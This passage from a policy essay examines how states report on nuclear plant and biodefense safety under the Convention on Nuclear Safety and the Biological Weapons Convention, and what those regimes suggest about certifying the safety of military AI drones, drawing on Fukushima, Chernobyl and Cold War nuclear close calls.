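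Governments adopted the treaty in June 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster. The Centre for International Law's *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) reproduces the text. The preamble recognizes that accidents at nuclear plants can do harm across borders, which is also why rivals want each other's drones to be safe. Each member must have nuclear safety laws, a regulator separate from whoever promotes nuclear power, and emergency plans that it tests. It must also report on how it meets these duties. The treaty does not limit how many reactors a member may build. It provides for no penalties or inspectors, and governments that disagree about how to apply it need only consult each other at a meeting.

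Officials designed the convention this way to attract as many countries as possible, especially those with potentially unsafe Soviet-designed reactors, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010). Hibbs reported in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (2015) that every country with nuclear power plants had joined except Iran, which had still not joined by April 2026.

Civil reactors should be an easy case for honest reporting. In the worked example of the two drone forces, states tested their weapons without any agreement as long as rushing gave them no military advantage. A government that neglects its reactors saves money but gains no military advantage over its rivals, and its own citizens live closest to the plant. If states won't report candidly on reactor safety, they are unlikely to report candidly on the safety of their weapons.

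### One three-year cycle

Member states peer-review each other's reports. They can question and advise the state that wrote a report, but not compel it. CNSC's *Overview of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a presentation by staff of Canada's nuclear regulator, describes Canada's experience in the review cycle that ended in April 2026.

Under the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), which the members have since updated, each government should write its report as a self-assessment that concentrates on unsolved problems. Canada's nuclear regulator spent about a year writing the country's report with the nuclear industry and other government agencies. Reports for the latest cycle were due on September 1, 2025. Other governments then had until December 15 to send written questions, and the answers were due on March 16, 2026. Canada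 received 161 questions from 30 members and sent 254 of its own to 22 members.

In April the members met in Vienna and split into seven country groups. The grouping method separates the countries with the most reactors, and the officers who run each group come from countries outside it. Canada shared a group with Ukraine, Romania and Armenia, among others. Its delegation gave a presentation and took more questions, and the group then agreed on a country review report.

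The review report can contain four kinds of finding. A Challenge is a difficult issue or a weakness that the country needs to fix, and a Suggestion is an action it needs to take to carry out the treaty better. An Area of Good Performance is something the country does well, and a Good Practice is something new that others could copy. Canada's group concluded that Canada had met its obligations. The group closed two of Canada's four old Challenges, added a new one, and awarded two Good Practices and six Areas of Good Performance. Canada must describe its progress on the open Challenges in its next report, for a meeting in April 2029.

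The group has to agree on its findings by consensus, and Canada is a member of its own group, so in principle a country can block any criticism it will not accept. According to the IAEA's guidelines, the country under review has also often identified its Challenges already. The Canadian staff wrote that peer review was "not always robust" because countries sometimes draft their own Challenges. Canada's new Challenge, for example, is to finish acting on recommendations it had already received from an independent assessment of its regulator's safety culture.

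A country that names its own weaknesses may be showing the candor the treaty is meant to encourage, or it may be choosing weaknesses it is already fixing and leaving out the embarrassing ones. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because governments keep their debates and the country review reports confidential.

### The April 2026 meeting in figures

The governments do publish a summary of each meeting, which they adopt by consensus. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) gives these figures for the latest one:

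| | Number |
|---|---|
| Members (97 states and Euratom, the European nuclear body) | 98 |
| Members that took part in the meeting | 87 |
| Members that submitted no report | 13 |
| Members that submitted a report late | 11 |
| Members that asked no written questions | 33 |
| Written questions | 5,481 |
| Questions answered late | 156 |
| Questions never answered | 79 |
| National reports public by the time of the meeting | 12 |

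None of the 13 countries that did not report has a nuclear power plant, so their missing reports are less of a concern. Among countries with working plants, only China reported late and only Mexico asked no questions. Governments answered almost 99% of the questions they received, which is impressive because the treaty has no penalty for not answering. Three members answered none, and the most worrying of these was Bangladesh, which the summary lists as building its first plant.

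An answer can still be evasive, and the public has little chance to judge. Only 12 reports were on the IAEA's website when the meeting took place. The IAEA posts the others 90 days afterward, unless the government concerned objects.

The groups issued 164 Challenges and 57 Suggestions, along with 22 Good Practices and 207 Areas of Good Performance, so praise slightly outnumbered criticism. They made less than one Suggestion per country that presented, which could mean that most plants are in good order or that reviewers held back criticism. Members also complained that different groups had applied different standards, despite new checklists meant to prevent this.

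### Who may report on the Zaporizhzhia plant?

The convention assumes that the government responsible for a plant has access to it. Russia has occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant since 2022, and Ukraine's regulator has no access to the site. In its national report for the 2026 meeting, Russia claimed that the plant had passed to Russian jurisdiction.

EEAS's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, condemned this claim on behalf of Euratom and 26 countries, and 11 others backed the statement. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) argued that only Ukraine could report on the plant and called a report from a state that neither lawfully owned nor regulated it "not credible". The *ENSREG WENRA Statement on Ukraine* (2026), from two groups of European regulators, had already objected to Russia's "irregular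 reporting".

The meeting had no means of settling the dispute. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's summary records that one unnamed member could only partly fulfill its obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict. A footnote adds that some members made "disagreeing statements" about reporting on the plant. Even this much took work, and the CNSC staff describe how Canada planned with like-minded countries to get the subject discussed in several groups.

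Ukraine has the legal right to report on the plant, but only Russia can examine it. Russia also has a motive for reporting that has little to do with reactors, since filing a safety report helps it claim the territory. The model of the drone forces left this motive out. Something similar could happen with weapons. If the invented state captured a battery of its neighbor's drones, both governments might claim the right to certify them, but only the invented state could take them apart. The neighbor would have to reject its certificate even if it described the drones accurately.

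### Japan's report before Fukushima

In its *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (September 2010), the Government of Japan assured the other members that "Japan has ensured implementation of the Convention on Nuclear Safety". Six months later, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

The treaty requires an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Čavoški, 2013) recounts that, after the accident, a commission set up by Japan's parliament called the regulator's independence a "mockery". Hibbs concludes that Japan had fallen short of the treaty's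 requirements on regulatory independence and the choice of safe sites.

Japan's government disclosed NISA's position within the ministry. A chart in its report shows NISA attached to the ministry's own energy agency. According to the text, NISA made its decisions without the energy agency's involvement, and a separate Nuclear Safety Commission supervised it. A foreign reviewer therefore had enough information to doubt that the separation was effective. The report was false in its judgment that the separation was good enough. NISA wrote the report, so it was judging itself.

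Japan misreported, but it may not have lied, because there is some evidence that the officials believed what they wrote. They had invited an IAEA team to review NISA in 2007, and they gave foreign readers the web address of the team's full findings.

Other evidence is less flattering. The IAEA team was due back in February 2010 to check on progress, but Japan postponed the visit, saying it would be more useful once NISA had acted on the advice. Čavoški also describes several times when NISA asked power companies to arrange for people to ask pro-nuclear questions at government seminars. The officials who made these requests must have known that their agency was helping to promote nuclear power. Probably most officials were sincerely overconfident and some preferred not to look too closely.

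The regulator could also unknowingly repeat other people's lies. Čavoški recounts that Tokyo Electric Power, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, had falsified inspection records, including a leak test in the early 1990s that government inspectors attended. The fraud came out only in 2002. Similarly, the Inspectorate could sign a false safety certificate in good faith because a contractor had faked the jamming trials.

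The drones are equally dangerous to the neighbor whether the Inspectorate is lying or mistaken, but the remedies differ. Removing the incentive to lie does nothing about an official who sincerely believes that the drones are safe. Someone outside the ministry has to test that belief, and a self-assessment does not include such a test. So Japan's report is consistent with the hypothesis that states are more honest about safety than about restraint, but it is a reminder that an honest safety report can still be badly wrong.

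### What the members think of their own reports

In late 2009, GAO sent a survey to 64 governments that belonged to the convention, and 32 completed it. The respondents included countries with and without nuclear power, and GAO promised not to publish anything that would identify their answers. They ran 404 of the world's 437 working reactors. Japan must have been among them, because it had more than 50 reactors and all the countries that did not respond had only 33 between them.

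One question asked how effective peer review was at encouraging various qualities in national reports. GAO recorded these answers, among others:

| Quality | Very effective | Somewhat effective | Neither | Ineffective | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comprehensive overview of the nuclear program | 17 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Describing and acknowledging problems | 13 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Enough technical detail to understand specific concerns | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
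| Greater accuracy | 8 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Of the 32, 26 thought that peer review helped make reports accurate, but only eight thought it was very effective at this, the lowest number for any quality GAO asked about. Governments seem to have trusted peer review more to make reports complete than to make them accurate.

Even this moderate praise came from interested parties, the governments that write the reports and review each other's. They answered more than a year before Fukushima, and nobody compared the reports with the plants. Half of the respondents told GAO that the convention was less useful because it had no performance measures, such as the number of times a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. Without such measures, respondents could hardly know whether reports had become more accurate.

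The reviewers are also state officials. Čavoški points out that the IAEA's own advisory group on nuclear safety had recommended using experts independent of the organizations that manage national programs. An official who reviews Canada's report may have to defend their own country's report the same day, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

GAO did hear of some effects. Chinese and Pakistani representatives said that the convention had influenced their governments to make their nuclear regulators more independent and effective. The United States, after other members questioned its 2008 report, agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits with its state governments and plant operators. If these accounts are right, governments can change what another state does by questioning it, even when they cannot force it to change.

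Privacy probably helped make the reports candid. About two-thirds of the respondents opposed letting the public watch the review meetings, and some governments told GAO that confidentiality had made their reports more comprehensive. The Russian weapons scientists were also candid in closed meetings with fellow specialists. But most respondents wanted the public to learn more about the results of the review meetings.

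### The Swiss amendment

Fukushima led some governments to ask for a stronger treaty. According to Hibbs, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA reviews and safety standards compulsory, but China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013, Switzerland proposed something narrower, an amendment setting specific safety targets for new and existing reactors.

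Countries mostly accepted the targets for new reactors in principle but disagreed about existing ones. The United States, which generates more nuclear power than any other country, objected along with other countries with older reactors. They argued that adding modern safety features would be prohibitively expensive and sometimes impossible, so plants would have to close. Most European governments supported the amendment, having made their own plant owners pay for upgrades for years.

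The members debated the proposal for eight days in April 2014 without agreeing. At a special conference in February 2015, they instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, a statement of principles that is not legally binding. Hibbs reports that France's regulator was disappointed that the statement did not strengthen the members' legal duties.

The governments that opposed the amendment objected to a rule that might force them to close plants, but they kept submitting reports and answering questions. Cost was one concern, but American regulators also thought that cheaper measures worked well enough, and reactor manufacturers worried that the targets might favor a competitor's design. Still, the episode suggests that states accept safety reporting more readily when it can't force them to make expensive changes.

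The amendment would have made the convention more like a restraint agreement. Unlike describing an old reactor, closing one means giving up a lot of electricity. The original treaty avoids this difficulty. Under it, members should plan to shut down a plant that they cannot make safe enough, but they may consider economic and social effects when setting the date.

Binding targets might also have made the reports less candid. Under the present rules, a government that admits to a weak reactor gets a Challenge and three years to work on it. If the same admission could close the reactor, the government would have a strong reason to understate the weakness. The amendment failed, so nobody knows how large this effect would have been, and safer reactors might have been worth some loss of candor. But the designers of a military AI agreement would face the same tradeoff. The invented state might admit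 in a closed meeting that its drones mistake combine harvesters for rocket launchers if the only result were advice, but it would be much less willing to do so if the admission grounded the fleet.

### How much carries over to military AI?

The convention applies only to a "land-based civil nuclear power plant", so it leaves out submarine reactors, the reactors that made plutonium for bombs, and the bombs themselves. Even for civil plants, it preserves each government's right to protect national security information.

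A sister treaty, the 1997 Joint Convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste, uses the same system of national reports and peer review but can also cover some military material. It excludes material in military programs unless a government chooses to declare it under the treaty or permanently transfers it to an exclusively civilian program.

States have reported on some waste from weapons programs. American reports under the Joint Convention, for example, describe the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico for waste from making nuclear weapons. But this waste no longer has any military use, and a rival can't learn how to defeat a warhead by reading how the United States buries contaminated gloves and tools. The nearest equivalent for the drone force would be a report on a model the army had already retired, which could describe its accidents frankly without helping an enemy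 much.

Neither treaty requires a state to report on the safety of a weapon it might use. With a weapon, an honest report may help an enemy, and a state may gain an edge by being careless, two problems that civil reactors mostly avoid. Reports every three years can also keep up with a reactor that may run for 40 years or more, but a drone's software may change dozens of times between reports.

A false report on a reactor is also easier to expose than one on a military drone, because a serious reactor accident releases radiation that other countries can measure. If a drone destroys the wrong truck, its owner can claim that the truck was the intended target.

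The convention will soon produce some reporting on AI in a dangerous, though civilian, setting. The 2026 meeting named the use of AI in nuclear safety work as an issue common to many members, and its president recommended that they describe their situation in their next reports. The members were already concerned about how to validate such systems and keep people in charge of them. If the next reports are detailed, they might give defense ministries a format to copy.

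The rule on separating the regulator would be harder to copy. Japan broke it by putting its regulator in the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and most defense ministries would struggle to do better. Even the Pentagon's test office answers to the same secretary as the forces that want the weapons. If the United States had to report on its military AI under a similar rule, its officials would have to explain, as Japan's did, why people in the same department were independent enough.

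## What do biological weapons declarations show about reporting defensive work?

Biological defense is a closer match for military AI than civil nuclear power, where a rival learns little of military use from a frank report on a reactor. Armed forces do much of the biological defense work themselves, and a laboratory that studies a germ to protect soldiers from it could also be studying how to spread it. Governments have been sending each other reports on such laboratories since 1987.

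Countries report their defensive biological work under the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The convention has 189 members and no inspectors. In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". In 1991 they extended the exchange to cover biodefense programs, past weapons programs, national laws and vaccine factories. The last revision of the reporting forms, in 2011, was minor. Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due on April 15.

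The treaty doesn't mention these reports, so they are politically but not legally binding, and members disagree about what that means. The UN disarmament office's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) treats reporting as a requirement for every member, but many governments regard it as voluntary.

### What governments have to report

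Three of the forms matter most here.

On the first part of Form A, a government lists every maximum-containment laboratory, the kind built for dangerous germs that spread easily and usually have no effective treatment. For each one, it gives the address, owner and size, describes the work and the germs involved, and states whether the defense ministry pays for any of the work. A country without such a laboratory only has to give the highest safety level its laboratories reach.

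In the second part, a country declares whether it has a biodefense program. If it does, it gives the program's objectives, budget, main lines of research and use of contractors. It also fills in a separate sheet for each facility that devotes a substantial share of its resources to the program, listing the laboratory floor area, the numbers of soldiers, civilians and scientists, the germs studied there, and any outdoor experiments with airborne germs. For example, Germany reported that its military microbiology institute in Munich had 65 staff, 41 of them military, and 1,325 square meters of laboratories in 2011, and had done no outdoor experiments.

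Form B covers outbreaks of disease that "seem to deviate from the normal pattern". The government gives the place, the suspected source, the number of cases and what it did in response. Members consider these reports especially important when the outbreak is near a laboratory listed on Form A. In 2011, however, they agreed that no universal standard exists for what counts as abnormal.

None of the forms requires a list of laboratory accidents. If a technician pricked a finger with a contaminated needle and nobody else fell ill, the government would not have to report it. On Form E, a government ticks a box to show whether it has laws, regulations or other measures on biosafety, but it does not have to describe how well its laboratories follow them. When members discussed the safe handling of germs in 1991, they concluded that other international bodies were already dealing with it.

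An accident belongs on Form B if it starts an unusual outbreak. UNODA's model is a British report on a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which infected 238 animals at eight premises in southern England. Britain gave the suspected source as "laboratory escape". The report was candid, but Britain could hardly have hidden the outbreak, because officials were already killing livestock and restricting the movement of animals. The example doesn't show that governments would report an accident nobody outside the laboratory had noticed.

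The forms therefore mainly cover what a country's laboratories can do and what they are for, and contain very little about how safely they work. They are weak evidence on safety reporting in the narrow sense, but much better evidence on whether governments will describe legitimate military work that looks like forbidden work.

### Many reports, few readers

Participation was poor for decades but has improved. Members sent between 78 and 92 reports a year from 2017 to 2021, according to *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's four-person secretariat. Of those years, 2021 was the only one in which half of the members took part. The total first passed 100 in 2023, when it was 104 or 106 depending on the source. CBW Events (2025), which publishes daily accounts of the treaty's meetings, gives 113 for 2024. Another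 108 reports had arrived by September 12, 2025, according to the unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), and the unit expected a new record by the end of that year.

Every member can read every report, but the public can read only those that governments choose to release. The public could read 35% to 40% of them between 2017 and 2021, 31 of 104 in 2023, and 35% in August 2025. The United States and Belgium each filed two versions in 2023, one public and one restricted.

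Even the officials who write the reports seldom read anyone else's. In late 2024 the support unit surveyed about 60 of the national officials who deal with the treaty, and its chief presented the results to delegates in August 2025 (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). Only 7% regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 29% never did and 30% hardly ever did. The unit can count the reports but has no mandate to analyze their contents, so it can't point out that a laboratory has doubled in size or disappeared from the list.

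Members also have no formal procedure for asking each other questions. A biological weapons report may never receive a written question, while a national report on nuclear power plants can receive more than a hundred.

### How accurate are the reports?

Nobody has compared the reports with the laboratories, so the best evidence is the opinion of people who work with the reports. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues) draws on interviews with 53 experts between May 2023 and January 2024, 38 of whom worked on or with national delegations and 15 of whom were independent. The team promised not to attribute remarks by name, then sorted the transcripts by theme and counted how often each theme came up.

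Many of the experts worried that reports contained errors or gaps, some of them deliberate. Several said that governments share only what they want to. They also thought a government was unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything that others could not already learn in other ways. If so, the reports are unlikely to contain the information a suspicious reader most needs.

The experts also described many innocent errors. Countries define biodefense differently, and key terms change meaning in translation. A foreign ministry official may not know which of several agencies runs the relevant laboratory, or may lack the authority to make that agency answer. Because members have no procedure for following up, a reader who finds a gap usually can't tell whether it is a lie or a clerical mistake.

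Governments submit reports in any of six languages. One expert recalled an estimate that translating them all would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the treaty's annual budget. Even rich governments therefore read selectively, often choosing neighbors or countries they already suspect. The support unit's new website can translate reports automatically, but only the public ones, because the software belongs to an outside company.

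The interviews are limited evidence. Shearer and colleagues invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries and interviewed experts from 24. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with countries that report regularly, so the sample leans toward governments that take the system seriously. None of the interviewees they name works for the Russian or Chinese government. Experts who suspect another country of leaving things out may also be wrong.

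### Why an innocent government might hide defensive work

The convention bans holding germs only in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Whether a vial of anthrax is legal depends on whether it is for testing a vaccine or filling bombs, so a foreign reader has to judge the owner's intent.

The kind of research a country does often doesn't show whether its work is offensive or defensive. For governments describing their past programs, UNODA lists the kinds of research that count as offensive and the kinds that count as defensive. Three kinds are on both lists: how germs cause disease, how toxins work, and how germs behave in the air.

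Britain's wartime program shows how close defensive and offensive work can be. In 1940 it set up a biology department at Porton Down. The department, which never had more than about 45 people, had to work out both how to defend the country against germ warfare and how to retaliate in kind. Its staff assumed that they could not design a defense without fully examining the methods of attack. By 1943 they had produced five million cattle cakes laced with anthrax. A reader could not have told from a form listing the department's staff, floor space and germs whether it was preparing a defense, an attack or both.

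A report on biodefense is therefore also evidence about restraint, whatever its author intended, so even a law-abiding government has a reason to leave things out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has a secret weapons program. Suppose also that 90% of states with such a program experiment with airborne germs, as do 30% of states with purely defensive programs.

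- If the state truthfully reports such an experiment, the rival should raise its estimate to 25%.
- If the state leaves the experiment out and the rival believes the report, the estimate falls to below 2%.

So a government that has done nothing wrong can look more innocent by concealing innocent work, but its rival can realize this too. If every state with an awkward experiment omits it, a report without one is no longer evidence of innocence, and the estimate stays at 10% even for a state that has done no such experiments.

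The government in the example conceals permitted defensive work because it resembles what the treaty bans. The Soviet Union's cheating was of a more familiar kind: it filed reports while running an enormous secret weapons program, lying about restraint to protect a forbidden advantage.

A hidden experiment, if discovered, also looks worse than a declared one. A government will weigh that risk against the suspicion that declaring the work would raise, and it will be most tempted to hide a project that is small, secret and hard to explain.

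### The American projects revealed in 2001

The United States had several such projects, three of which the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, to learn how well the original would have worked. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment on the open market, to find out whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. It had used the factory to make harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax. The Pentagon's intelligence arm was planning to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it.

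The government maintained that all three were defensive and legal. The bomblet was the hardest to defend because the treaty's exception for protective purposes applies to germs, while its ban on weapons covers any equipment designed to use germs "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Critics argued that a bomb counts as a weapon whatever its builder wants to learn from it. Defenders replied that a model without a fuse or live germs, built to study a threat, was not designed for hostile use.

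Whether the United States should have declared the projects is a separate question. Its annual reports had mentioned neither the bomblet nor the Nevada factory. The case for declaring them is that Form A covers biodefense research anywhere under a government's control and lists the study of airborne germs among the subjects to address. But a government has to summarize only the "principal" activities of each program, and it fills in a separate sheet only for facilities that devote a "substantial proportion" of their resources to biodefense. A small project inside a large contractor's laboratory might not meet either threshold.

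The omission did damage that the wording doesn't fully excuse, because a reader of the American reports would have thought they described all of the country's biodefense work. If Washington had discovered that Iran had secretly built a germ bomblet and a factory, it would have been unlikely to accept that both were for defense.

The case fits the argument that the incentive to conceal spreads from weapons to defense, but doesn't prove it. The agencies had other reasons for secrecy. Declaring a vaccine test might have revealed that the vaccine had failed, and describing the Nevada factory might have helped someone build another. Intelligence agencies also keep projects secret out of habit. Several of these motives probably contributed.

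The secrecy around defensive work also helped to block a verification system meant to catch offensive work. Negotiators had spent years on a legally binding protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. Officials told the *New York Times* that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection.

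Similar suspicions continue today. Russia wants a new form for declaring military biological work that a country does on another country's territory, and complains that the states doing such work report nothing about it. Several experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought the proposal was politically motivated. One said the information would be interesting in principle, but feared it would be used to create disinformation. A government with harmless laboratories abroad might reasonably refuse to fill in such a form, and its refusal would look suspicious.

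### Is an incomplete report better than none?

The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of civil-society groups that defends the declaration system, argues that nobody can assess whether states comply without information on what they are doing. The chief of the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit takes a narrower view. He told delegates in 2025 that the declarations were never designed for assessing compliance and can't replace verification.

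Even an incomplete report gives readers a baseline. If a country lists one high-containment laboratory for ten years and satellite photographs then show a second, other governments can ask why the reports list only one. Without the earlier reports, the new building would not stand out. An omission can also embarrass a government later, as the American omissions did, which gives officials some reason to be careful.

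A baseline also lets an honest government correct itself. Britain described its past weapons program in 1992. Twenty years later, officials reviewing old files found records of wartime experiments with livestock diseases that the first account had left out, and Britain published a correction. Readers could see exactly what had changed from the 1992 account.

The country that writes the report gets some of the benefit. Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that collecting the information had taught them which laboratories their countries had and where their rules were weak. A defense ministry that had to list all its AI systems might learn similar things.

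However, most of these advantages depend on somebody reading the reports and asking questions, which is the weakest part of the system. The officials in the survey seem to know this, since 77% of them saw value in discussing the reports collectively.

### The negotiations in late 2026

Members have been trying to strengthen the treaty since 2023 through a working group that decides by consensus. The group held its ninth session in Geneva in August 2026, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) covers it day by day.

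On the last day, the delegates provisionally agreed on the whole section about confidence-building and transparency, after Iran and the United States had both asked for more time at lunchtime. The section is meant to balance proposals for changing the annual reports against proposals for other voluntary measures.

The verification text was almost as far along, with most of it provisionally agreed, but it would only set up another working group to discuss verification, not a system of inspections. Delegates were still arguing about what the group should discuss and whether its results could be "legally binding", a phrase the United States had questioned.

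No government has to stand by the paragraphs it accepted unless the members adopt the whole report. The final session is scheduled for December 7 to 11, 2026, and a review conference would then take up the results in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, said in August that he was optimistic but warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

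Switzerland has suggested that some of the annual reports might eventually become legally binding declarations within a verification system. This would give governments a stronger duty to report and other states a better chance of catching omissions. Like the binding targets once proposed for reactors, it would also make candor riskier, because admitting to an ambiguous project might lead to an inspection. Governments might then report more laboratories but describe the work there more cautiously.

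### One test record, two meanings

Military AI has the same ambiguity, often within a single test. Suppose the invented state has certified that its drones never attack people. The Inspectorate sends volunteers into a field of derelict trucks and checks whether the drones detect them and break off the attack. The drones detect the volunteers in 96 of 100 trials. This is a good safety result, but it also shows that the state has software that reliably finds people, and a programmer might need to change very little to make the drones attack them. The neighbor could see the result as proof of care or as a warning.

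Other tests raise the same problem. The army has to fly a drone without an operator to find out what it does when it loses contact. If the state has promised that a human will approve every target, a record of those flights may look like practice for breaking the promise. A team that builds an AI hacking agent to test the state's own defenses is in much the same position as the CIA with its bomblet, since only the agent's purpose distinguishes it from a weapon.

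The state could leave such tests out of its safety reports, even if it had kept every promise. The omitted tests would often be the most demanding, so the neighbor would see a weaker safety program than the state had.

Biodefense looks suspicious because it resembles what the treaty bans, which suggests that this pressure will be strongest where states have agreed to limits. If two states exchanged safety reports without having agreed to any limits, a test record could still reveal a capability, but it could not suggest that a state had broken an agreement. This favors certifying safety alone, but the advantage may not last, because governments are already discussing limits on autonomous weapons and on AI in major military operations. A state that expects such a limit in five years has a reason to keep its test reports vague now, since a rival could later search them for evidence that it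 had built what the new agreement forbids.

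## Why might a state overstate the safety of its military AI?

A government would have reasons to exaggerate the safety of its drones even if it had no rivals. Its defense ministry has to satisfy voters, soldiers, allies, arms buyers, courts and its own superiors. Most of them will form an opinion of the drones long before any foreign government reads a certificate. Once the ministry has told these people that the drones are safe, it can't easily tell foreign governments otherwise, because a frank certificate sent to twenty of them would soon be in the newspapers at home.

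### Who wants to hear that the drones are safe?

Voters seldom ask about weapons testing until something goes wrong. A government that calls its AI drones safe keeps the program funded and puts off an argument about it. If the claim is exposed as false, the people who made it often avoid any damage this may do to careers. For example, suppose a hidden fault has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident each year. An official who changes jobs after three years has an 86% chance of leaving before an accident happens.

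Soldiers are harder to fool because they use the system. A false claim of safety persuades them to fly the drones instead of leaving them in their crates. If they catch the army lying, they may stop trusting the drones even where the drones work well. But they learn only about common faults from experience. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that more than 100,000 American personnel use Maven, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and recommends targets. Most of them could use it for years without meeting a fault that affects one target in 10,000.

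A state might overstate a weapon's safety so that allies will let it operate near their forces. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as an anti-radar missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. An ally that loses a crew this way will hold its own inquiry, as Britain did, and may then refuse to fly near the weapon.

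Safety helps sell weapons, and buyers can rarely check it before they pay. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how Palantir now emphasizes protecting civilians, and connects this to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. Exposure of one unsafe product could hurt sales of a seller's whole catalog, since a customer who learns that one drone attacks combine harvesters will wonder whether the others are safe.

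Less obviously, the prospect of court cases gives a state a reason to overstate safety. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A favorable test record for the targeting software helps a commander argue that relying on it was reasonable. A record of known faults weakens that argument, so a cautious lawyer may prefer that nobody writes the faults down. But if the test record is found to be false, a strike that had looked like a mistake may look reckless.

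Finally, engineers may overstate safety because they are under pressure from their superiors. Suppose a director has promised the minister a working drone by June. The engineer testing it can report a pass and meet the deadline, or report a failure and explain it to an angry director. If anyone discovers that a pass was false, everybody who signed off on it shares the blame. Directors who punish bad news hear less of it, and they may then assume that the system is safe.

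### Lying about Chernobyl

Pressures like these can lead a government to lie about what it knows. They can also lead an organization inside the government to hide faults from ministers, who then repeat a falsehood in good faith. Sometimes a state overstates safety because nobody knows about the fault.

The Soviet government lied, at least by silence, after a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded early on April 26, 1986. The authorities began evacuating the nearest town the next afternoon but did not tell most Soviet citizens or the rest of the world what had happened. On the morning of April 28, radiation set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometers away. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they had no information. That evening, Soviet television broadcast a statement a few sentences long. Kyiv held its May Day parade as usual, although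 the wind had carried radiation to the city. Mikhail Gorbachev did not address the country about the accident until May 14.

This spared the government embarrassment and a panic for a few days, but it kept no military secret from the United States and exposed the government's own people to radiation they could have avoided.

In August 1986, a Soviet delegation gave foreign experts in Vienna a long account of the Chernobyl accident. The experts had expected evasions and were impressed by how much they heard. But the delegation put most of the blame on the plant's operators and said too little about a design flaw. Under some conditions, lowering the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly raise its power. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, yet the Chernobyl operators had not been properly warned about it. The IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety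 largely accepted the Soviet account in 1986, then published a revision in 1992 that gave the design much more of the blame. A government can therefore gain credibility by admitting one embarrassing fact and use that credibility to hide another, in this case a flaw in a reactor design that several other Soviet plants were using.

Even at Chernobyl, some false statements were mistakes rather than lies. In the first hours after the explosion, the plant's managers told Moscow that the reactor was intact, partly because the radiation exceeded what many of their meters could measure.

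### Hiding faults from the government

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified records and interviews to test two competing theories against how American forces had handled nuclear weapons. According to high reliability theory, an organization that puts safety first, trains hard and builds in backups can run a dangerous technology with almost no serious accidents. According to normal accidents theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, some systems are so complicated, and their parts affect each other so quickly, that serious accidents will eventually happen.

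Sagan found that the United States had many more nuclear close calls than the public record had suggested, although its record of no accidental nuclear explosions seems to favor the optimists. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases, but faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead. The pilots thought a war had started. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

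In the same crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana hurried the first Minuteman missiles into service and rigged the launch system so that they could have fired without orders from above. According to Sagan, officers later altered evidence to keep their superiors from finding out. If President Kennedy had assured the Soviet leader that week that nobody could fire an American missile without authorization, he would have unknowingly told him something false.

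Sagan gives several reasons why such organizations learn little from their close calls. The causes are often unclear. Leaders prefer to blame operators, so operators hide their mistakes. Secrecy keeps one unit from hearing what went wrong in another. All of these reasons would apply to the drone force. The Inspectorate can ground the fleet when it learns of a serious fault. This is good for safety, but it gives a battery commander who needs the drones next week a reason not to report the fault.

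Sagan's close calls ended safely, and one can fairly argue that the officer on the runway is an example of the backups working. That is reassuring about the risk of accidents but less so about the reliability of reports, because the public learned of some of these episodes only decades later, and superiors may never have learned of others.

### The school in Minab

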